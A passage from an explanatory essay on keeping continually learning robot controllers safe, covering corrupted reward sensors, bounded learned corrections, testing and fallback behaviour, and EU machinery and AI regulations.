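The effect of a safety penalty also depends on how it enters training. When Coursey and colleagues moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the loss, the results were identical to those of EWC without a safety penalty. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. Since the results were identical, it seems to have had no effect at all, probably because a recorded cost is a fixed number and so gives no gradient for changing the weights.

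These experiments covered only abrupt changes, and the learners were given the time of each one. They also used soft safety limits, which restrict violations on average. A speed limit near people has to hold every time, and none of the eight methods guarantees that.

### When the feedback is wrong

Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degrading sensor can corrupt the learning signal. Suppose a camera scores an arm's placements, and a knock to its bracket shifts its measurements by 1.4 mm. A frozen policy that doesn't use the camera keeps placing parts correctly, although the camera reports errors. A policy that learns from the camera's scores shifts its placements by 1.4 mm to remove the reported error. Its reward returns to normal, but every part is now outside the 0.5 mm tolerance. More data from the same camera would reinforce the mistake.

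Bad sensor readings can also cause trouble even when the system isn't learning. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor vulnerabilities, describes stabilizers that overcorrect in response to false motion readings and shake the machine.

Before accepting an update, the software should check the sensor that supplies the reward. If that sensor is a camera, the software can point it at a fixed mark or compare its readings with those of a sensor that has a separate mounting and cable. If either check fails, learning should pause until a technician finds the cause. Operators need to know when the fault began so they can discard everything the controller has learned since.

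### Limiting and testing updates

A cap on the size of each update does not limit the total change, because many small updates can add up. Engineers can instead limit the learned part of each command:

command = tested command + learned correction, with the correction kept between −L and +L.

If L is 2 N·m, the learned part can offset a moderate rise in friction, but a bad update can't move the torque more than 2 N·m from the tested controller's command. The cap also limits how much the learned part can compensate for a badly worn joint. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) similarly adds a neural network's command to that of a conventional controller. Because the conventional controller does not depend on the network, engineers can adjust it separately when a monitor estimates a fault's severity.

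A new policy can first run in the background, calculating commands while the old policy controls the robot. This reveals where the two policies' commands differ widely, but not whether the new commands would work. The new policy can then control the robot at low speed, alternating with the old one so that both face the same wear and temperature. Even 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, by the 3/n rule.

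Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring performance and safety limits throughout deployment and keeping a fallback policy ready. Saving old versions makes an update easy to undo, but restoring an old policy does not reverse wear in parts such as the gearbox. Technicians should therefore test the saved policy periodically on the machine in its current condition.

A separate safety controller should enforce limits on speed, force and working area, whatever the policy commands. The learner must not be able to change those limits. The safety controller also needs its own sensors, since otherwise one faulty encoder could give wrong readings to both it and the policy.

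### When stopping is unsafe

After a shock, a fixed arm can usually brake and hold its position. A walking robot may fall if it does the same. In a simple model of balance, a robot moving at speed v, with its centre of mass at height h, can come to rest by placing a foot a distance

d = v · √(h / g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 m/s and a height of 0.9 m, that distance is about 0.3 m. If the robot locks its joints in mid-stride, before the foot gets there, it topples forward and may hit someone. A better fallback is to take another step or two and then crouch. This requires working legs, so engineers need to test it with a weak or dead joint too.

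A car that stops in a freeway lane relies on the drivers behind it to avoid a collision. At 30 m/s, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 110 m to stop. If the car has stopped beyond a bend with only 80 m of visibility, that driver can't avoid it by braking alone. The car should normally continue to the shoulder or an exit, but it needs working steering and enough working sensors to get there. Without them, stopping in the lane may be the least dangerous option. Designers therefore need several fallbacks, including some that work when very little of the car's equipment does. False alarms also matter more here than in a factory, because an unnecessary stop creates a new danger.

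### What the rules require after sale

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions. As summarised by the European Parliament, it requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" through machine learning, as well as machines with such safety systems built in. A learned policy that only moves an arm would probably not need this assessment if a conventional safety controller enforced the limits, which is another reason to keep the policy separate from the controller.

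It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network that engineers froze before sale. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the behaviour evolved during training. Intertek would gain business from this broad reading, and regulators may not adopt it.

The regulation also covers changes to machines already in use. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), anyone who modifies a machine must assess the risks. Anyone who makes a substantial physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. A manufacturer that sells a continual learner therefore has good reason to specify in advance what the learner may change.

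The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to remain accurate and robust throughout their lives. If these systems keep learning, their developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs distort later inputs. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026). The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

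For machinery, however, most of these duties no longer apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write them into the Machinery Regulation, including the requirements for robustness and post-market monitoring. Until it does, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Unless the Commission acts first, robot makers will have to comply with the assessment rule in January 2027 before they have the detailed requirements for AI.

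The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 the complete installation. The new edition makes the requirements for safety functions, such as protective stops, more explicit and adds requirements for cybersecurity. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Part 2 relies on a risk assessment of the whole installation, so a change in the robot's speed, tool or working area calls for a new assessment, even if a learning algorithm made the change.
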